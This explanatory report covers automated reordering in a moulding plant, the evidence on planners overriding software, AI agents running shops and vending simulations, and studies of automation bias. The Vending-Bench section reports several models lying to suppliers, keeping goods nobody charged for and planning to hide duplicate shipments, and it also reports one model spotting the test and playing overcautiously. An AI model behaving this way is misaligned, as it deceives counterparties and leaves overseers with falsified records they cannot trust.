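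Small delays matter too. If delivery takes 10 days instead of 9, the chance of avoiding a shortage falls from 95 to 69 per cent. If it takes 11 days, the chance is 30 per cent. Some orders will still arrive in time, so the planner may blame the shortages on bad luck.

Correcting the number can also cause a problem. The reorder point jumps by 300 kg, and the system may suddenly order every material from that supplier. If deliveries slowed because the supplier had too many orders, and its other customers make the same correction, the queue gets even longer. A planner who expects this can spread the extra orders over several weeks.

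### Wrong records, minimum orders and constant replanning

Suppose a machine wastes 1 kg of resin a day and nobody records it. After 100 days, the stock record is 100 kg too high, so the system reorders when only 319 kg is left. The chance of avoiding a shortage is then about 13 per cent.

A larger error can stop the ordering altogether. If the last bag runs out while the record still shows 450 kg, the line stops and the software has no more usage to subtract. The record stays at 450 kg, above the reorder point, so no order goes out. A regular count of the bags would catch this, as would an alert for any material that is normally used every day but has not been used for two days.

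The system must also count stock already on order when it compares stock with the reorder point. If it counted only the stock on the shelf, it would order another 1,000 kg every day until the first delivery arrived, and the plant would end up with 9,000 kg, more than seven months' supply.

Minimum order sizes can force a plant to buy more of a slowly used material than it can use before the material expires. Suppose the plant uses 2 kg of a pigment a day, the pigment keeps for six months, and the supplier sells at least 500 kg at a time. The plant can use about 365 kg before the rest expires. A system that accounts for the minimum but not the shelf life will propose the same wasteful order every time. A planner might find a supplier with a smaller minimum, which could cost less overall even at a higher price per kilogram.

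Many planning systems recalculate their requirements every night from the latest customer orders. If a customer moves an order forward by a day, the system may propose earlier deliveries of every material in the product, then reverse the proposals the next night when the customer changes its mind. Planners call this nervousness. Suppliers get contradictory requests if the changes go out automatically, and if they don't, the planner gets many alerts that mostly cancel each other out. The deadband that stops repeated alarms works here too. The system can ignore changes of less than, say, two days, and leave an order alone once the supplier has started on it. However, it will then respond more slowly when demand really does change.

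### Do overrides make forecasts more accurate?

A planner's change to a forecast is easier to judge than a change to an order, because anyone can later compare the original and changed forecasts with what customers bought. Once a planner changes an order, nobody can see what would have happened under the original one.

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and one retailer before and after planners changed them. The changes improved accuracy on average at the manufacturers but not at the retailer. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

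One likely explanation is that a planner needs a definite reason, such as the loss of a customer, to make a large change, whereas a small change may only be a reaction to last week's sales. Likewise, few people cut a forecast without bad news, but they may raise one just because a salesperson is hopeful. At the moulding plant, a planner who halves the forecast after a customer cancels is probably improving it, while one who adds 5 per cent because the past few days felt busy is probably adding noise.

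The value of an override also depends on what data the system already uses. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, describes the usual system as a simple statistical method that uses a single series of past figures, with planners then adjusting the result for exceptional circumstances. Planners have less to add when the system already includes promotions, customers' plans and market data, so the benefit at the three manufacturers could well be smaller with today's software.

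### Do overrides make orders and stock decisions better?

The evidence on orders comes mostly from shops. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 item-store combinations across five stores of a supermarket chain. Store managers consistently moved some of the system's proposed orders from busy days to quieter ones.

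The managers' changes had little to do with predicting demand. They accounted for the work of filling shelves and the extra sales that well-stocked shelves might bring, both of which the system ignored. The researchers then wrote a new ordering rule that copied what the managers did. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. So if a planner makes the same change every week, the system is probably missing a cost or a constraint, and an engineer should add it to the rule. For example, if a planner always moves deliveries away from Monday because the forklift driver is busy, software can do that without an override.

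Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, ran an experiment with a retailer of car spare parts whose managers could override a data-driven tool. Overall, the overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions. But the managers did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones.

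This pattern makes sense if the managers' advantage came from knowing things the tool didn't. A new part has a short sales history, so the tool has little data, while a manager may know which cars will soon need it. For a part with ten years of sales, the history probably contains most of what a manager knows, and an override mainly adds the manager's mood and recent memories. This evidence comes from a single retailer, and managers elsewhere may have better or worse information.

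Overrides have had similarly mixed results in online pricing. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at the fashion retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. Some kinds of override improved the company's results and others harmed them, and software could partly predict which would do harm. A plant could try to predict this for orders too, letting planners override freely where their record is good and asking for a reason where it is poor. But it would need a lot of overrides to learn from, and many plants have too few.

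### How far do the retail findings apply to plants?

A plant often knows its production schedule for the next week or two, and that schedule largely determines how much resin it will use, whereas a shop has to guess what customers will buy. The plant's surprises are more likely to come from scrap, wrong records and late deliveries. A planner who talks to the supplier every week may hear about a delay before it shows up in any system. The studies of shops and spare parts were not designed to measure the value of that kind of knowledge.

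Shortages also cost more in a plant. A supermarket without one brand of shampoo may sell another, but a plant without one grade of resin may have to stop a line. Planners have a reason to order too much, because a stopped line is far more noticeable than three extra pallets. Van Donselaar and colleagues make a similar point about shops, where managers may reject advice from a cost-minimising system because their own incentives differ.

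Ordering too much is also a poor way to prevent a shortage. If a planner raises an order from 1,000 to 1,200 kg, the extra 200 kg arrives on the same lorry as the rest, so it doesn't help if the lorry is late, whereas ordering a few days earlier would.

The spare-parts experiment probably applies best to a plant's own store of spare parts, which also holds many items with irregular demand. The manufacturers in Fildes and colleagues' study are a closer match for production materials, and their planners improved the forecasts on average. It seems reasonable to expect that large, well-founded changes will also help in plants and small habitual ones will do harm, but the size of the effect may not be the same.

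### An AI agent runs a shop

An AI agent can do parts of a buyer's job that a reorder formula can't, such as finding a supplier, reading emails and negotiating a price. In early 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the agent chose what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and, without the agent knowing, played the wholesalers.

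The agent handled basic restocking well. It tracked stock, reordered items when they ran low and quickly found suppliers for unusual products. But it lost money because it quoted prices without checking its costs and let customers talk it into discounts. Its biggest loss came from buying many metal cubes, which had become a craze in the office, and selling them for less than it paid. It also invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist.

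The second phase, described in Anthropic's follow-up report on *Project Vend* (December 2025), used newer models and better tools. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Its prices went up and its promised delivery times got longer, but both were more realistic. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic considers the required procedures one of the most effective changes, but it is hard to say how much each change contributed, because the team made several at once and the staff had also grown tired of asking for discounts.

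Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager. The manager cut discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled the number of refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. Both were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The agent could not pay for anything itself, so a person saw every purchase first.

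A tiny café in Stockholm, which Andon Labs opened in 2026 with human baristas and an AI manager, had more trouble with ordering. The AI manager bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). On some days it ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

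Petersson of Andon Labs thinks the agent lost track of earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. An ordinary stock system avoids this mistake because it keeps open orders in a database. The agent needed that list in its context whenever it ordered. Ordering the eggs was a different kind of mistake, because even a complete record of past orders would not have included the fact that the café couldn't cook.

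### The latest results from Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulation, which makes them easier to compare. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds wholesalers online, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, so the agent needs a second source. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

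The table combines results that Andon Labs published in September 2026 with November standings from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
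| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Progress has been fast. Grok 4.3, an earlier model from xAI, finished with $35. The best agents still fall well short of what seems possible. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and Gemini 4 Carbon made about a quarter of that. Models that are stronger in general don't always rank higher. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came twelfth.

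Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation as a test and remembered details from a paper about it. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a trap. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40 per cent more for the same goods, according to 新智元. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the poor result. The café's agent had the opposite fault, so a plant can't assume an agent's mistakes will all be in one direction.

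Some agents made money dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers, for example about the prices a competitor had offered. GPT-6 Sol kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it made more money than any of the three.

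The instructions said that only the final bank balance counted, and a plant could give an agent better instructions. Even so, these habits would be serious in a factory. If an agent hides a duplicate delivery, the stock record is wrong from that day on. If it releases material it has promised to withdraw, a faulty batch of resin could end up in a customer's product. A balance sheet would show none of this, so someone would have to compare the agent's messages with the deliveries and invoices.

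An agent may be more useful if it supplements the reorder formula instead of replacing it. It could read the supplier's emails, which the formula can't do, and tell the planner that delivery now takes 16 days. Ordinary software would keep the list of open orders and do the arithmetic. If the agent misread an email, the planner would only have to make a phone call.

### Which orders can run unattended?

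Whether a system should reorder a material by itself depends on both the value of the order and the consequences of a mistake. For a £50 box of gloves, paying a planner to review the order may cost more than the mistakes the review would prevent. A truckload of standard resin is expensive, but if the system orders it a week too early, the plant will still use it. A cheap seal that fits only one machine can stop production for days if nobody orders it.

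A high cost of stopping the line can be a reason not to have a person approve each order, because waiting for approval adds to the delivery time. If the planner takes two days to approve the order for flame-retardant resin, the chance of avoiding a shortage falls from 95 to 30 per cent. To make up for the delay, the plant would have to reorder when stock falls to about 505 kg instead of 419 kg. It is usually better to let such an order go out at once and have the planner check the delivery date, provided that the plant can cancel the order or use up any surplus.

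Substitutes make shortages less serious. If the plant can switch to another supplier's resin the same day, the system can run with less safety stock and less supervision. Often, though, a customer has approved only one grade, and the planning system may list a substitute that the plant isn't allowed to use.

Short shelf life has the opposite effect, because surplus stock becomes waste. Supermarkets automated the easier goods first, and van Donselaar, van Woensel and colleagues (2006), in *Inventory control of perishables in supermarkets*, note that developers had designed automated ordering mainly for products that keep. Plants have the same difficulty with adhesives, paints and some pharmaceutical ingredients. The system needs each batch's expiry date as well as the total quantity, because 400 kg that expires on Friday provides little reserve.

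For the moulding plant, the result might look like this.

| Material | What matters most | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gloves and cleaning supplies | Cheap, easy to replace | System orders |
| Standard resin | Expensive, but the plant will use it | System orders; planner reviews unusual quantities |
| Flame-retardant resin | The line stops without it | System orders at once; planner checks the delivery date |
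| Adhesive that keeps for three months | Surplus becomes waste | System orders up to what the plant will use in time; planner approves anything more |
| Custom part for one customer | No other use and no returns | Planner approves every order |

Even routine orders need limits. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) describes unsupervised pricing software that offered a textbook for $23 million, and another failure that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Upper and lower price limits would have stopped both. An ordering system can likewise hold any order that is more than twice the usual size, costs much more per kilogram than the last one, or would not fit in the store alongside deliveries already on their way.

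The plant should also stop ordering a material automatically when the numbers behind its reorder point become doubtful, such as when there is a new supplier, a new product or a stock count far from the recorded amount. A planner can then approve the orders until the plant has learned from a few deliveries how long the supplier takes and how much the line uses.

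## How often do people follow wrong automated advice, and do experienced operators do so too?

An operator can override wrong advice only after noticing that it is wrong. Researchers have tested how often people notice by putting students in charge of simulated plants, with software that diagnoses faults correctly many times in a row and then makes a mistake. In several of these experiments, a large minority of students followed the wrong diagnosis even though they had the data to reject it. It is less certain how often experienced operators would do the same, because few experiments have used them and the most debated one did not include any wrong advice.

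### One wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a part such as a valve or sensor failed. An alarm then came on, and the student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the matching repair. The repair took a minute, during which the student controlled the affected part by hand. Students also had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, which divided their attention.

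The students trained for four and a half hours and passed a test on the faults. On the second day, the researchers divided them at random into four groups of 14. One group worked without help, and each of the others had a different version of a diagnostic aid. The versions gave the same diagnoses but differed in how much they did afterwards. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

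Students checked the aid's diagnoses by clicking on gauges and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to confirm most faults, but for the hardest ones students also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours, then got the nineteenth wrong.

| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault | Students who got the nineteenth fault wrong |
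|---|---|---|
| No aid | Longer than with any aid | 1 of 14 |
| Named the fault | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Named the fault and listed the steps to take | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Named the fault, listed the steps and carried them out once the student approved | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

The nineteenth fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified it. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43 per cent) followed its wrong diagnosis. The differences in this rate between the three versions of the aid are small enough to be due to chance. All three versions gave the same diagnoses. Students with the most automated version approved them faster than the others but did not follow the wrong one more often.

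The aids were still useful overall. Students who had one diagnosed nearly all of the first 18 faults correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for students without one. Even counting the nineteenth fault, the students with an aid got about 98 per cent right. If *r* is the share of diagnoses the aid gets right, and people catch 57 per cent of its mistakes, then

share of faults diagnosed correctly = *r* + 0.57(1 − *r*).

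This is higher than 91 per cent when the aid is right more than about 79 per cent of the time. But the formula treats all faults as equally important, so an aid that fails mainly on rare, dangerous faults could improve the average and still make a plant less safe. The 57 per cent would also change with the aid's record, because people check more carefully after seeing it fail.

### Why opening the data is not enough

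Most of the students kept checking the aid's diagnoses, so the errors cannot be explained simply by a lack of checking. Across the three blocks with the aid, the students opened 93.5 per cent of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis. Over time they stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which saved effort without making their checks less conclusive. However, students with the most automated aid often skipped the adjustments needed to confirm the hardest faults.

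Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped part of the check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid.

Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than usual, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit. Students who missed it went through the contradictory readings as quickly as those that agreed with the aid. While the aid was working correctly, the two groups had spent about the same time per reading, so a supervisor could not have used their speed to predict who would miss the mistake.

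Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". For example, if the screen rates a pump bearing as healthy, an analyst at the moulding plant may open the vibration recording and glance at a graph that shows damage without registering it.

This weakens the case for a common safeguard, software that blocks approval until the person has opened the supporting data. In the experiment, such a rule could have changed the outcome for at most seven of the 18 students, because the other 11 opened the data without it. A log of opened screens also shows only that someone opened them. A plant that counts clicks as checks would have recorded those 11 students as having checked the data.

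Earlier experiments with the same simulated plant suggested that incomplete checks played a larger role. In work by Bahner and colleagues, most participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had not verified it properly, and only a minority of those who checked everything followed it. So requiring people to open the data may prevent some errors, but a plant should not rely on it to prevent most of them.

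### What did the students see?

The first experiment did not rule out that the 11 students had noticed the contradiction and decided to believe the aid anyway. Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students, using only the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end. The researchers then asked what the aid had said, which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

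Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but only one could correctly report the contradictory information, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it had been much lower. The fifth had looked at two readings but could not recall how they compared. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar gaps.

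The evidence that people can look at a reading without taking it in therefore includes direct questioning of only four people. Some of them may also have noticed the low flow and misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis, though they had very little time to forget. But the two experiments agree that people sometimes follow wrong advice even after checking the relevant information. Of the 29 students who followed wrong advice, 16 had opened everything they needed to reject it.

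These results support Parasuraman and Manzey's earlier argument, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias depends partly on attention, as complacency does. Someone who expects a reading to agree with the aid may not process it closely enough to notice a contradiction. Researchers had usually treated the bias as a mistake in weighing evidence, in which a person knows that the machine and the gauges disagree but trusts the machine too much. In the second experiment, only one of the 11 students who erred seems to have known about the contradiction.

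The explanation matters when someone investigates a mistake. If an operator saw that a gauge contradicted the automated advice and chose to ignore it, a manager can ask why. But an operator who looked at the gauge without taking in its value has no reasoning to explain, and may honestly insist that the gauge was normal.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from earlier studies that automation complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. They found that practice alone does not overcome complacency, that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that the bias can affect teams. A second person who looks at the same screen with the same expectation may therefore miss the same evidence that contradicts the automated advice.

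### How much does experience with the aid matter?

The second experiment also varied the students' experience with the aid before its final mistake. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session as well. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 followed the aid | 3 of 22 followed the aid |
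| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 followed the aid | 2 of 22 followed the aid |

Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow it when it failed again (4.5 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent). This is the main evidence for training people with deliberate failures. It fits the finding that instructions alone do little, since many students in the first experiment followed the wrong diagnosis despite an explicit warning.

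A longer run of correct advice made no clear difference. Fewer students erred after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, but that may well be due to chance. Twenty diagnoses over two hours are also weak evidence of whether people stop checking after years of daily use.

The students' trust ratings were a poor guide to how much they checked. In the groups that worked for two hours, trust fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. These students did not check less as their trust returned. On average, they opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed throughout the session, compared with 92 per cent for students who had not seen a failure.

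The share of people who followed wrong advice varied between experiments, from 20 to 75 per cent. With the same kind of aid, 36 per cent of students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis in the first experiment and 20 per cent in the second. The students in the second experiment had an extra practice session, which may have helped, but the groups were so small that the difference could also be due to chance. In the earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues, the share was 21 per cent in one and 75 per cent in another.

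### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid can also fail by giving no advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the two kinds of failure in *Complacency and automation bias in the use of imperfect automation* (2015). Participants in a simulated process-control task used an aid that worked correctly for several trials, then either gave a wrong diagnosis or stopped giving diagnoses. Wrong advice reduced participants' diagnostic accuracy much more than missing advice did. Those who lost the aid took longer and became somewhat less accurate.

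A likely reason is that someone with no diagnosis knows they have to find one, while someone with a wrong diagnosis may think the work is done. This is another reason for a diagnostic system to report when it cannot reach a diagnosis. Such reporting does not help when the system fails silently, as with a loose vibration sensor, because the analyst then has no reason to start a diagnosis.

### A diagnostic tool in an alarm flood

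Diagnostic software could be especially valuable in an alarm flood, when nobody has time to read each alarm. Ung (2025) tested this in a doctoral thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*, using a simulated chemical plant called the Tennessee Eastman Process. The plant includes a reactor and the equipment that separates its products, with 41 measurements to watch and 12 controls to adjust. Ung and colleagues added alarms and screens modelled on those in industry.

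Twenty chemical engineering students each handled two alarm floods, one with the tool and one without. In the easier flood, the plant had lost its supply of a raw material, and the first alarm indicated the cause. In the harder one, the proportions of the incoming materials were wrong, no alarm clearly described the problem, and the student had to open a valve by hand to let in more of one material. One flood produced 15 alarms and the other 27.

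The students believed the tool was automatic, but the research team had written its messages in advance. After three alarms, it showed two or three possible faults with a percentage for each, and updated them after six and nine alarms. After 12, it showed one fault with 90 per cent confidence. The students could click a button to highlight the alarms connected with each possible fault.

Students who used the tool better understood what was happening in the plant and reported a lower mental workload, particularly in the harder alarm flood. Eye-tracking showed that they spent less time looking at the alarm list and more at the tool and the plant's main performance figures. This is an efficient use of attention when the tool is right, but if it is wrong, the alarm list may contain the evidence against it.

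In another study for the thesis, with 20 participants, the tool gave wrong diagnoses. The participants then understood the situation less well, gave fewer correct answers and took longer to respond. They said they trusted and relied on the tool less, but they continued to follow its wrong diagnoses.

People may follow advice they distrust because they have no better diagnosis. In an alarm flood, a person has to act before the plant shuts down, and the tool's suggestion may be the only specific one available. Manzey's students had an alternative because they had practised diagnosing every fault by hand. This explanation is a guess, and a study could test it by comparing people who can diagnose the fault unaided with people who cannot.

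A manager should not rely on a trust survey to find out how people use an automated aid. Ung's participants trusted the tool less but still followed it, while some of Manzey's students regained their trust but kept checking the aid.

Ung's results on the tool's benefits are also easier to apply to plants than those on its mistakes. The team could decide in advance that the tool would be right, and the experiment showed what a correct tool might achieve. The software and the plant determine how often a real tool would be wrong and whether it would show 90 per cent confidence when it was. Ung recommends further research with experienced operators.

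### Does more automation make failures worse?

Manzey and colleagues review several experiments on whether a wrong diagnosis does more harm when the aid also proposes or carries out the response, and the results conflict.

Sarter and Schroeder tested airline pilots in a simulator in 2001. Ice was building up on either the wings or the tail, which require different responses. One aid identified the kind of icing, and another also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right. When the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response. Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated military command task, where wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended one specific choice.

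Lorenz and colleagues found something different with an early version of the life-support simulation, in which one aid carried out the repair by itself unless the person vetoed it. People with this aid spent longer checking its diagnoses and coped better when the automation failed completely. But they had a fixed time to use the veto, so they were under different time pressure from the others. In Manzey's experiment, the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not clearly depend on how much the aid did.

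In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 studies that had varied the degree of automation. Higher degrees of automation were associated with better performance and lower workload when the automation worked properly, but with worse performance when it failed. They were also associated with poorer situation awareness, which means knowing what the process is doing and where it is heading. The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

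If this rule held in a plant, automating each further step from noticing a fault to acting on it would make ordinary shifts easier and bad ones worse. An engineer could then choose how far to automate by considering how often the automation fails and how much harm a failure does.

However, most of the evidence for the rule came from students. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies included non-students, and that in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. The four studies also had conflicting results. More automation improved routine performance in Sarter and Schroeder's study but worsened it in the one with military personnel.

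Researchers disagree about how to interpret another of the four studies. Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with software that detected possible collisions. The controllers did better with the software than without it when it worked, and somewhat worse when it was unreliable, though the second difference could easily be due to chance. Jamieson and Skraaning recorded the study as showing no effect of automation on any measure, while supporters of the lumberjack effect have counted it as evidence for that effect.

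### The experiment with nuclear crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the rule with eight crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole power station and its control systems. The crews used software that guides operators through written procedures, at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was fully manual work.

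The crews spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system, and one of its valves stuck open. The software then could not go on to the next step. Later in the session, a new disturbance triggered the relief system, and the reactor then shut down automatically. Each time, the crew had to close another valve quickly to stop coolant escaping through the stuck one.

Crews scored higher on situation awareness as automation increased, and the effect was large. Automation had no detectable effect on their workload or on how well they dealt with the failure. The lumberjack effect predicts instead that crews with more automation would understand the situation less well and respond worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

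Jamieson and Skraaning also had some support from other nuclear studies, which they described in a presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when crews had lost track of the plant and found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the crew seemed to be following events. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that high automation had not caused the expected harm.

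In a 2002 experiment in France, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. The lumberjack effect predicts this gain in efficiency, but it also predicts costs that the experiment did not find. The experiment is weaker evidence about professionals because the presentation reporting it describes the participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another. The participants also worked alone and did not have to use the software.

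### Was it a proper test?

Three researchers from the 2014 analysis and another colleague disputed the conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They raised five objections, some stronger than others.

The most important objection from Wickens and colleagues is that in the nuclear experiment a valve failed while the software kept working. The lumberjack effect is about people whose automated support disappears or misleads them. They note that a more automated aid might well help a crew handle a faulty valve, so the lack of harm would not be surprising.

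In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Jamieson and Skraaning argue that researchers define automation failure either so narrowly or so broadly that the model explains little. They use three aviation events to show the problem with the narrow definition. In the 2009 Turkish Airlines accident, for example, automation acted on false information from a sensor. A loose vibration sensor could give a plant's software false readings in the same way. Operators would reasonably call this an automation failure, but an experiment that only switches the aid off would not cover it.

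This is a good argument for studying more kinds of failure, and software that gets stuck because of a faulty valve is probably common in plants. But the nuclear experiment did not test wrong advice. The software stopped when it could not continue, and it never reported to the crew that the stuck valve had closed. The experiment therefore cannot show whether licensed operators would have rejected a false diagnosis.

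The measure of situation awareness is another weak point. After each scenario, operators rated how important various measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the measure responded as expected in another simulator experiment, and that indirect measures of awareness were accepted in the 2014 analysis itself. Both points are fair, but the ratings are still weak evidence of whether a crew knew the state of the plant at a particular moment. The finding that automation improved awareness is therefore less certain than the finding that it did no detectable harm.

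Wickens and colleagues also thought that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), which added data from two more test scenarios and again found no effect of automation on response time or performance. They put the chance of detecting an effect in the larger data set at 94 per cent. That figure assumes an effect of a certain size, so a smaller one could still have gone unnoticed, but the new analysis makes a large effect unlikely.

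As automation increased, the operators reported poorer cooperation with the software and more difficulty staying involved, as the lumberjack effect would predict. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar software. The complaints are not evidence that performance got worse, but a plant should take them seriously in either case, because experienced operators may notice a difficulty before it shows up in their results.

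The fifth objection is that the nuclear experiment did not measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect is a predicted trade-off between better performance in ordinary conditions and worse performance when automation fails. The experiment can provide evidence against the predicted harm during failures, but not about whether automation helped the crews in ordinary work.

### The debate since 2024

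The 2024 article drew fifteen commentaries and revived the argument over the nuclear crews. Critics pointed out that the same kind of valve failure occurred in every scenario, so the crews would have expected it after the first time. This is a serious problem for a study of surprise, because Manzey's second experiment shows how much one failure can change people's behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the crews did not simply learn the answer, because some never found the right solution and others found it late or used it in one scenario but not the next. That shows the task remained difficult, but not that the later failures surprised the crews.

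Supporters of the lumberjack effect also cite accidents. Gawron's 2019 list contains 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and in more than half of them, the crew had lost track of what was happening. This shows that experienced professionals can have trouble with automation in real work. The list cannot show how often this happens, because it leaves out the flights on which crews noticed a failure and dealt with it. It also doesn't show that more automation makes the problem worse.

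Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, argues for studying how several people and machines respond to a failure as a system. In a plant, this might include the control-room operator, the field operator who can look at the valve, and the engineer who set up the software. Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the connections between them matter but worry that if every bad outcome counts as an automation failure, nobody will be able to test the idea.

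The two sides now agree more on research methods. Many of the commentators agreed that experiments should include more realistic failures, and none defended the usual practice of having an aid fail suddenly for no apparent reason. The two sides still disagree about how far results from students apply to professionals.

Jamieson and Skraaning's strongest argument is that the lumberjack effect should have appeared when licensed crews did realistic work if it is meant to guide the design of safety-critical plants, and it did not. The strongest counterargument is that no experiment with licensed plant operators has yet combined an unexpected failure of the aid, a good measure of awareness and a comparison with routine work. The nuclear results make it hard to treat the effect as universal, but they do not show that experienced operators are safe from wrong advice, and the airline pilots in Sarter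 and Schroeder's study evidently were not.

### What can students and single failures show?

Experiments with students are good for showing that an effect can occur and why. Because researchers assign students to groups at random, the aid is very probably the reason that only 24 of 42 students with it identified a fault, compared with 13 of 14 without it. Simulations also let researchers record every reading a person opens, which few plants could do. Researchers learned only from these records that many of the students who erred had opened the right data.

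These experiments are much less useful for estimating how often an operator in a real plant would follow wrong advice. An operator with twenty years' experience knows what a normal nitrogen flow looks like and might notice a bad reading at once. But the same operator may have seen an aid give correct advice for years, and so may pay less attention to each reading than a student on the second day. Experience could therefore make operators either less or more likely to follow wrong advice, and the existing experiments do not establish which effect is stronger.

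The students also lost nothing if the simulated capsule ran short of oxygen, whereas an operator could be hurt or lose their job. On the other hand, the students knew that researchers were watching them and had only a few hours' work to do, while an operator may be woken at night to cover a colleague's shift.

A single unexpected failure is the most realistic kind to test, because a good aid seldom fails. An aid that makes one diagnosis a day and is wrong once in 200 would make a mistake every six or seven months. But a person can experience a first failure only once, so each participant provides one result and the experiment needs many participants. If 36 per cent of people followed wrong advice from one aid and 50 per cent from another, researchers would need nearly 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Manzey and colleagues had 14 in each group,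 which was enough to show that having an aid mattered but too few to show whether one version was safer than another.

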